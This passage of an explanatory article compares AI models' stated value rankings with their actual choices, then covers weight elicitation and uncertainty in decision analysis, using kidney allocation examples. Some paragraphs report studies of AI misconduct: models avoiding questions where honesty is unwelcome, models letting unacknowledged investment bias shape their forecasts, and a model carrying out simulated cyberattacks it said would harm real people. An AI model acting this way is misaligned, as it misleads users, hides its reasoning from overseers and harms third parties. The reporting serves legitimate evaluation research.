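P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A value that leads another by 200 points wins about 76 per cent of the time. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, comparing values instead of patients.

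The ratings leave out how much of each value is at stake. Suppose a model gives privacy and care equal weight, but most of the dilemmas set a serious breach of privacy against mild distress. The model will choose privacy nearly every time, so privacy will rank above care. If the dilemmas set serious distress against a trivial breach, care will rank higher, though the model's weights are the same. The ranking therefore describes the model's choices in these 3,000 cases, but doesn't show how much of one value the model would give up for another in a new case.

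The team got stated rankings by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose between the names of two values, for every pair of values, in both orders and in five wordings. The correlation between these rankings and those based on the models' decisions was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first in their decisions. Adding definitions of the values hardly changed the stated rankings, so unclear terms probably didn't cause the mismatch.

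With only 16 values, two unrelated rankings will often have a correlation of this size, so the negative signs don't show that the models act against their stated values. The correlation would need to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be clearly different from zero. The stated rankings were therefore of little or no use for predicting the choices. One reason may be that the question "Which is more important to uphold: privacy or care?" includes no amounts, just like Morton's question about saving money or saving lives.

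Chiu and colleagues also found that the value rankings inferred from models' choices were more consistent than the rankings the models stated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its statements, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. But the scores for choices measure agreement across settings, such as healthcare and education, while the scores for statements measure agreement across different wordings of one question. The figures don't show whether rewording the dilemmas would change the choices.

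Differences between the chosen rankings can matter in practice. Care ranked in the top three for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and for DeepSeek V3, but only 10th for GPT-4.1 and 11th for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, an AI grading a student's essay for technique notices a coded plea for help about problems at home. Gemini and DeepSeek chose to tell a human, and the other two did not.

The rankings were also somewhat related to behaviour outside the dilemmas. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to do better on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests (correlation 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to do worse (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had a statistically significant correlation, when chance alone would produce about one. However, many of the models belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent models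 would.

### When models can decline to choose

A forced choice doesn't show whether a model has a firm priority or none. In January 2026, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues repeated the test in *Mind the Gap* on 24 models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Claude. In some conditions, the models could also answer that two options were equal or that it depends. The team excluded these neutral answers when calculating the rankings.

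| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May give a neutral answer | Must choose | Much higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May give a neutral answer | May give a neutral answer | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the middle row probably comes from dropping neutral answers, which made up between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers about values, depending on the model. If a model has no preference between creativity and wisdom, forcing it to pick one adds noise to its stated ranking. The remaining comparisons, in which the model expressed a preference, match its choices better.

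The low correlation in the bottom row mostly reflects a lack of data. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. A model that is neutral in 98 per cent of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 60 choices for ranking 16 values, which form 120 pairs. A low correlation based on so few choices doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

A neutral answer also means different things in the two tasks. "It depends" is a sensible reply to a general question about privacy and care. In a dilemma that supplies the facts, it may show real conflict or just be a safe answer. An AI grading the essay can't stay neutral, because if it doesn't report the cry for help, nobody finds out. A forced choice is therefore closer to what the model will face in use, while the neutral option shows which of its choices might easily have been different.

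Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model follow its stated ranking by putting that ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few small models followed their rankings slightly better, but many followed them less closely, including all the Claude models. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will apply a list of 16 priorities just because the list is in its instructions.

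### The reason a model names

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (June 2026), Freedman and Toni asked models which attribute had mattered most in the choice they had just made, a more specific question than how they rank abstract values. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer.

The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on all four. For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic model to the choices on 400 pairs, then tested it on 100 new pairs. They showed every pair in four versions, varying the order of the attributes and the options.

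To find the attribute that drove a choice, they multiplied each attribute's coefficient by the difference between the options on that attribute, then took the attribute whose product most favored the predicted choice. Suppose efficacy has a coefficient of 1.5 and safety has 1.0. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2.0, so safety drove the choice. A model's answer that efficacy drove it would be wrong by this measure, even though efficacy has more weight in general.

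The fitted models predicted 80.4 per cent of the new choices. The attribute the language model named matched the calculated driver only 61.0 per cent of the time. Asking the language model to score each attribute in a separate conversation gave a similar result, 61.3 per cent.

Many of the mismatches occurred where the top two contributions were nearly equal. In those cases, the named attribute differed from the driver 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one attribute was far ahead. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the border on the label, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3 per cent of their answers.

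Both figures depend on the fitted model, which could be wrong about which attribute drove the choice. Freedman and Toni checked this by taking 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the fitted driver, deleting one of the two and asking again. Deleting the driver changed the choice in 59 per cent of cases, and deleting the named attribute changed it in 36 per cent. The fitted model was therefore the better guide to what mattered, but the named attribute often mattered too. The test is less clean with people, because they may remember the deleted fact.

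Extended reasoning didn't reliably make the reports more accurate. For policy choices, it raised GPT-5-nano's match rate from 55 to 75 per cent, but the reasoning version of Ministral matched in only 46 per cent of cases, compared with 66 per cent for the ordinary version.

### Training a model to use known weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, obtained better reports from older models. They gave each of 100 characters one type of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Each type of option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. They then trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

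The models learned the weights well. Plunkett and colleagues fitted weights to the models' new choices, and these correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When asked in separate conversations how heavily they were weighting each attribute, the models reported weights that correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 and 0.50, respectively.

Random weights make this a stronger test than one based on whatever priorities a model already has. Anyone can guess that most people like high ceilings, so a model could report a plausible weight for ceiling height without any information about its own choices. Nisbett and Wilson raised this problem about people's explanations. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so guessing wouldn't help. Plunkett and colleagues confirmed this by asking the original models, which hadn't seen Macbeth's choices,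 the same questions. Their answers barely correlated with the fitted weights (0.10 and −0.01). The models that had seen Macbeth's choices made their own in other conversations, so they couldn't work out the weights by looking back at them.

The fitted weights matched the intended ones at 0.84, which also limits how much of the shortfall can be due to poor measurement, since very noisy weights couldn't have matched that well. If the noise is random, correcting for it would raise GPT-4o's 0.54 to about 0.64 at most, so the reports were informative but far from exact.

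The researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Their reports became more accurate, with correlations rising to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom the models had never learned specific weights. For these characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result for people, from the study of homes and films, is about 0.8, although that figure averages correlations within individuals.

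Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models two separate habits, acting on Macbeth's preferences and describing them. This may not matter to a user who only wants an accurate report, but it would if later training changed one habit and not the other.

A model's statements about its ethical values may reflect how it was trained to talk about them more than how it makes choices. Developers train models in how to talk about honesty and privacy, but probably not in how to describe Macbeth's preferences about ceilings. Chiu and colleagues tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o and found that its stated ranking of values did not predict its choices. The two correlations aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o could evidently give useful reports about some of its decisions. Researchers could test whether ethical values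 are different by training a model on random weights for life-years, waiting time and dependents, then asking it for those weights.

### Long conversations and real tasks

Most of these tests consist of single questions, but users argue with a model over many messages. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, October 2026) studied whose values prevail when a model's values conflict with a user's. It tested Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with another model playing the user. Each conversation lasted ten turns and involved one of two conflicts from Schwartz's theory: self-direction against security, or universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power.

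The researchers pushed each model towards one value, either through its instructions or by altering its internal activations as it wrote. To measure the effect, they trained a simple classifier to detect values in those activations. Without this push, the models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When the model and the user favoured opposing values, the side that matched this initial leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether that side was the model or the user made little difference.

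Some effects faded quickly, which was hidden by averaging over a conversation. In one condition, Qwen3-14B had instructions to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. Its score in favour of self-direction fell from 2.10 after the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Altering the model's activations sometimes had a more lasting effect, but altering them in certain directions made the model repeat itself until the text was useless.

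The classifier measures which value a response seems to express rather than a decision, and nobody checked its scores against human judgement. The user was also simulated. The results are still a good reason not to rely on a model's first answer. For example, a hospital that tells a model to prioritize waiting time should check that it still does so after a doctor has argued for a younger patient over several messages.

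The dilemmas are also hypothetical. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that hypothetical choices don't really reveal preferences, because they have no consequences. They had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated penalty was 310 Elo points, which means a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. A model could therefore rank truthfulness first and never lie, but still avoid situations where being truthful is hard.

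More capable models had more coherent preferences in these experiments, with fewer cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). But coherent choices in one kind of task may not predict behaviour in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models their consistently preferred outcomes as a reward for better work. They concluded that such preferences don't show what motivates a model elsewhere.

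Values can also affect answers to questions that aren't about values. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a user mentioned a possible investment and asked Claude models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. The models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. They didn't acknowledge this influence in their answers or their written reasoning, so asking for reasons wouldn't have exposed it.

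The most serious mismatch appears in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026). In simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often carried out a cyberattack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

### What a model's stated weight means

A person's stated weights sometimes express their values better than their choices do. It is harder to treat a model's stated weights as authoritative in this way. The people responsible for the system have to decide which priorities it should follow, and the stated weights can help them only by predicting what the model will do or by showing what its developers have taught it to endorse. Only a comparison with the model's choices can show whether the weights predict what it will do.

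The prediction is of little use if it changes with the wording. Suppose a hospital uses ten different wordings to ask a model how to weight life-years gained and waiting time when allocating kidneys. The ranges for both factors stay the same, but the ratio of the life-years weight to the waiting-time weight varies from 1.5 to 3. Patient A, who would gain more years of life, ranks above patient B, who has waited longer, only if the ratio is above 2.5, so the wording decides which of them gets the kidney. The average of the ten ratios would depend as much on the wordings the hospital chose as on the model.

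*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the deployment context shifted models' preferences far more than paraphrasing the question or reordering the options did. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by large factors. An organisation therefore can't safely assume that a model's stated weights from a published test will hold in its own setting, with its own instructions.

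Much of the method for testing people also works for language models. The questions still need to give the range of each attribute, and the useful cases are still those where rival weights lead to different choices. Order effects matter too, since Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position. Repeating a question needs more care, because many researchers set a model to give its most probable answer every time. It may then repeat itself almost perfectly and still change its answer when someone rewords the question. A model also doesn't get tired or reflect between sessions, so asking again two weeks later reveals little unless the vendor has updated it.

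A hospital could start by asking the model for its weights several times, wording the question differently and opening a new conversation each time. It should then give the model pairs of patients for which the stated weights would favor one patient and equal weights the other, using the same instructions and patient records as in real use, and show each pair in both orders. It can also ask a different model to guess the weights. If the guesses predict the first model's choices as well as its stated weights do, the stated weights add nothing. Some of the pairs should come at the end of a long conversation in which a user has argued for one of the patients. The hospital should repeat the whole test whenever the vendor changes the model, because new training could alter the choices, the stated weights or both.

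## Deciding when the weights are uncertain

Almost everyone's weights will shift a little when an analyst repeats the questions, rewords them or compares the answers with actual choices. Depending on the options, the same shift can reverse a decision or leave it unchanged.

### Finding the switching point

The switching point is the ratio of weights at which two options tie. For patients who differ only in life-years and waiting, the ratio is the life-years weight divided by the waiting weight. The patients tie when this ratio equals one patient's lead on waiting divided by the other's lead on life-years, each as a share of its range. Patient B has waited six years longer than patient A, which is the full range, and A leads by ten life-years out of a range of 25, or 0.4. The switching point is therefore 1/0.4, or 2.5. The usual weights of 0.5 for life-years, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for dependents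 give a ratio of 1.67, so B gets the kidney, and the ratio would have to rise by more than half for A to get it.

That margin is smaller than it sounds, because any weight added to life-years is taken from waiting. Moving a little over 0.07 of the weight from waiting to life-years is enough to overcome the margin.

Now suppose A's rival is patient J, who would gain 11 years of life, has waited five years and, like A, has one dependent. J has waited four years longer than A, on a criterion with a six-year range, and A would gain nine more years of life than J, on a criterion with a 25-year range.

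| Pair | Winner with the stated weights | Switching ratio | Rise needed to reverse the result | Swing points for waiting at the switch, if life-years get 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, by 0.10 | 2.5 | 50% | 40 |
| A and J | J, by 0.02 | 1.85 | 11% | 54 |

The respondent gave waiting 60 points. Someone who answers in tens could easily have said 50, which would give the kidney to A instead of J. Real allocation scores can be just as sensitive to the weights. In a lung example from *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), a larger weight on medical urgency might have put a different patient first.

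*Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* calculates how much weight accuracy must get to change a hospital's choice between two diagnostic AI systems. One system scores 4 out of 4 for accuracy but 2 for both privacy and fairness. The other scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for both privacy and fairness. The more accurate system wins only if accuracy gets more than about 0.67 of the total weight. Accuracy gets that much in only one of the five clinical settings, the emergency department, where the more accurate system wins by 3.4 to 3.3.

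The scores and weights are hypothetical, and the result in the emergency department depends on both. If the second system scored 3.2 for accuracy instead of 3, it would rank first there too with the same weights. An analyst should therefore vary the scores as well as the weights. It is also hard to judge whether accuracy deserves two-thirds of the weight without knowing how many missed diagnoses separate a 3 from a 4.

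### Reporting an interval

An analyst can report the range of a person's answers instead of a single number. Suppose a respondent gives 45 to 75 points to waiting over several interviews. B beats A throughout that range, so the choice between them is the same whichever answer is used. J beats A only above 54 points, which is 70 per cent of the range.

Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, measure robustness in a similar way, as the share of acceptable weights that produce the same ranking or the same winner. They also propose a version that gives partial credit for slightly different rankings. Partial credit suits a university league table better than the allocation of a single kidney. Chen and Jagadish warn that a stable ranking is not necessarily the right one.

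The 70 per cent figure is also not the probability that J has the stronger claim, because it rests on treating every number from 45 to 75 as equally plausible and depends on the units. Expressed as a ratio of life-years to waiting, the same interval runs from 1.33 to 2.22, and J wins in only 58 per cent of it.

Reporting a separate interval for each weight can make a decision look less certain than it is. Suppose a person gives life-years, waiting and a third criterion weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 in one session, and 0.40, 0.23 and 0.37 in the next. B beats A both times because the ratio of life-years to waiting stays near 1.7. But a report that lists life-years as 0.40 to 0.60 and waiting as 0.23 to 0.35 also allows 0.60 for life-years with 0.23 for waiting, a combination the person never gave and which would favour A. The analyst should report the interval for the ratio, or keep each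 session's weights together.

Intervals require extra interviews and may still be too narrow, because repeating one method can't reveal that method's bias.

### Looking for options that do well throughout

If the options aren't fixed, the analyst can search for one that does well under all plausible weights. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) did this for the future energy supply of Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. They first interviewed stakeholders about their objectives, then used a computer model to generate 691 carbon-free plans costing at most 30 per cent more than the cheapest. Eleven stakeholders, counting a pair who answered together as one, gave swing weights for the objectives.

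No plan was in every stakeholder's top 10 per cent, but all the plans in those top groups used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the data centre at full capacity. The university could therefore commit to those two parts while people still disagreed about the rest. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th, depending on the stakeholder.

This approach took two rounds of interviews and a detailed model of the energy system. Its results also depend on which plans the model generates and what share of them the analyst counts as top plans. The top 5 per cent might have more parts in common than the top 20 per cent.

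The stakeholders also largely rejected the weighted sum, because they didn't want good performance on one objective to make up fully for bad performance on another. Bergup and colleagues instead used

V = (Σ wᵢvᵢ^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ = 0.2. Setting γ to 1 gives the weighted sum, and lower values penalise an option more for a very bad score. With the usual kidney weights, this formula gives J 0.47 and A only 0.11, because A has the worst possible score for waiting. J's narrow lead becomes a large one, so an analyst who varies only the weights may miss the larger uncertainty.

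A transplant service can choose the patient who minimises the worst possible mistake. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies robust optimisation, which similarly protects against the worst case, to weights generated by language models. Suppose waiting gets between 45 and 75 points. At 45, A leads J by 6 points, and at 75, J leads by 14. Choosing J therefore risks a mistake of 6 points, rather than the 14 risked by choosing A. But worst-case rules give the least typical answers the most influence. If a single stray answer extends the interval down to 30, A could lead by 16, which makes A the safer choice.

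Sometimes uncertainty about the weights hardly matters. In a study of wastewater planning near Paris, described in Eawag's *Department Environmental Social Sciences*, researchers surveyed 655 citizens and found that the best options held up across a range of preference profiles. The result was similar in the Swiss study, where one wastewater system came first or second in 92 per cent of surveys and interviews.

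### Using only the order

If a respondent can rank the attributes but keeps changing the weights, the analyst can settle some cases with the ranking alone. Suppose the respondent is sure only that the full range of life-years matters at least as much as the full range of waiting time. Patient K would gain ten life-years and has waited three years, but is otherwise like patient A. A leads on life-years by 0.4 of the range and K leads on waiting time by 0.33, so A scores higher under every set of weights consistent with that ranking.

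The ranking alone doesn't determine whether A is better than B or J. Analysts often convert a ranking into weights with a formula such as the one in SMARTER, which gives the first of three attributes 2.2 times the weight of the second. With that ratio, B scores higher than A, and A scores higher than J. But the respondent never stated that ratio, and the points they gave favoured J over A.

Rankings are quick to collect, and Aubert, Schmid and Lienert (2023), in *Can online interfaces enhance learning for public decision-making?*, suggest them as a simpler task for online surveys. But rankings still depend on the range of outcomes for each criterion. For example, if every patient would gain between 10 and 20 years, this respondent should rank waiting first.

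### Asking by two methods

In *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, Zheng and Lienert (2018) interviewed ten stakeholders twice about wastewater infrastructure in Switzerland. The decision involved 19 objectives and six real options. In the first interviews, the stakeholders gave weights using a variant of swing weighting and described how much they valued different levels of each objective. In the second, they compared pairs of hypothetical options, and the researchers inferred the weights and those values from their answers.

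The two methods identified similar best options, but some individuals' preferences differed considerably between interviews. Zheng and Lienert attribute these differences largely to people forming their preferences as they answered. Because the second interviews took place after people had already thought through the problem once, it is hard to separate this explanation from the effect of the method. The similar best options also do not show that either set of weights is accurate.

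Suppose swing weighting gives a kidney respondent a ratio of 1.67 and their choices imply 2.0. Both ratios favour B over A, so the analyst doesn't need to resolve the disagreement if that is the only decision. For A and J, the two methods give different answers. Averaging the ratios gives 1.83, which narrowly favours J but is a number the respondent never gave. The analyst should instead show the respondent A and J, explain what each method implies and ask what the person was thinking about in each interview. This takes a second interview and an analyst who can run both methods, so it makes most sense when important cases fall between the two ratios.

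### Showing people what their weights imply

People can also check their weights by looking at what those weights imply. An interviewer might tell the respondent that, under their weights, one year of waiting offsets two and a half years of life, show which patient the weights favor in several pairs, and ask whether anything should change. This tests the whole set of weights, whereas revising pairwise ratios tests only whether the answers are consistent with each other.

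Aubert and colleagues tested such feedback in an online survey about wastewater, with 769 Swiss residents in the final sample. Everyone ranked six options and gave swing weights for ten objectives. Some also answered trade-off questions, saw the two sets of weights side by side and could redo their answers. They could also compare their own ranking of the options with the one their weights produced.

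People who got this feedback learned slightly more about wastewater, but they found the survey more demanding and were slightly less confident in their stated preferences. Of the people who started the ordinary version of the survey, the researchers lost 56 per cent with feedback and 44 per cent without it. They lost even more in a version presented as a game, partly because a server failed.

Feedback may also have led some people to give careless answers. Forty people who received feedback gave nearly equal weights to everything or nearly all the weight to one objective, compared with two people who didn't receive it. The paper's regression did not show that feedback caused this difference, probably because one of the four groups had no such answers, which makes the estimates unreliable. Giving equal weights is an easy way to make two methods agree, so better agreement after feedback doesn't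 prove that people thought more carefully.

The choice of examples can steer people too. A respondent who sees only cases in which a young parent loses to someone who has waited longer will probably lower the weight on waiting. An interviewer can reduce this risk by using a fixed rule to select cases, including some in which the young parent wins, and by asking for a reason before accepting a change. To test for steering, the analyst can randomly assign respondents to two groups and show each group a different set of cases. If the groups' revised weights diverge, the examples are influencing the result.

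Feedback on a whole policy has the same problem. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, explains that the OPTN's kidney committee used the community's answers only to set the first weights. The committee then looked at simulated outcomes and set goals, such as shorter travel and equal access for patients who are hard to match. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. The committee could then explore the results on an interactive website.

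This lets members see how a weight affects patients, but the goals and the simulator both shape what they learn. Several goals were to keep priorities close to current policy, and this favours the status quo. None of the models tested for the committee could reliably simulate how long a kidney spends in cold storage without a blood supply. Members could easily give too little thought to an outcome that the simulator doesn't show.

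### Sending hard cases to people

Some conflicts will remain, including cases where respondents say they are undecided. The service can refer these to a group discussion or a named decision-maker. In the kidney exercise, several participants suggested handling patients who can no longer have dialysis through an exception process instead of comparing them with everyone else. Temple reports that the kidney committee endorsed a framework for review boards in 2023 and continued to discuss how to monitor them.

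Discussion can bring out facts and reasons that the survey missed, but confident speakers may dominate it. A single decision-maker is faster, but may apply their own weights without stating them. The service should require a written reason for each decision and check whether similar patients get similar treatment. Because it can't convene a meeting each time a kidney arrives, it also needs a rule in advance for pairs like A and J, such as a lottery whenever plausible weights favour different patients.

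### When stakeholders disagree

Averaging stakeholders' weights can hide that most of them oppose the result. Suppose six members of a ten-person committee have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and four have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first six would give the kidney to A, but the average weights are 0.54, 0.26 and 0.2, so the kidney goes to B. This happens because the other four favour B by a wide margin, and averaging counts the size of that margin as well as the number of people. A committee might accept that, but it should know that it is overruling a majority.

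Averages also depend on who took part. In Larkin's report on the kidney exercise, 65 per cent of participants were transplant hospital professionals and 1 per cent were members of the public or others. Larkin gives one average that counts every person equally, so it mostly reflects the professionals. Larkin also gives an average that counts six groups equally, so each person in the smallest group has about 65 times as much influence as each professional. The report also shows each group's priorities separately and advises the committee to look at comparisons on which people disagreed, which is more useful than either average.

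Even separate averages for each group can hide disagreement within a group. In Bochum, stakeholders who ranked the energy plans similarly didn't belong to the same official groups, so an average for university managers, for example, could have combined people who wanted quite different plans. Bergup and colleagues suggest a joint workshop to discuss the trade-offs and find a compromise. Beforehand, the analyst can show which options each person's weights favour, so that participants discuss their conflict rather than an average that none of them holds.

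### What to disclose

A report on elicited weights should include:

- who took part, how the organisers recruited them, and how many dropped out;
- the exact questions, including the worst and best level of each attribute and any other facts that respondents saw;
- the scoring curves and the formula that combines the weights, and whether respondents accepted them;
- how much each person's answers varied between sessions and methods;
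- each person's original and revised weights, without names, along with the feedback they saw and their reasons for any change;
- the switching points for realistic cases, and how often plausible weights favour different options;
- how the analyst combined people's weights, and how many people's own weights favour a different result;
- who settles unresolved cases, by what rule, and when the organisers will ask for the weights again.
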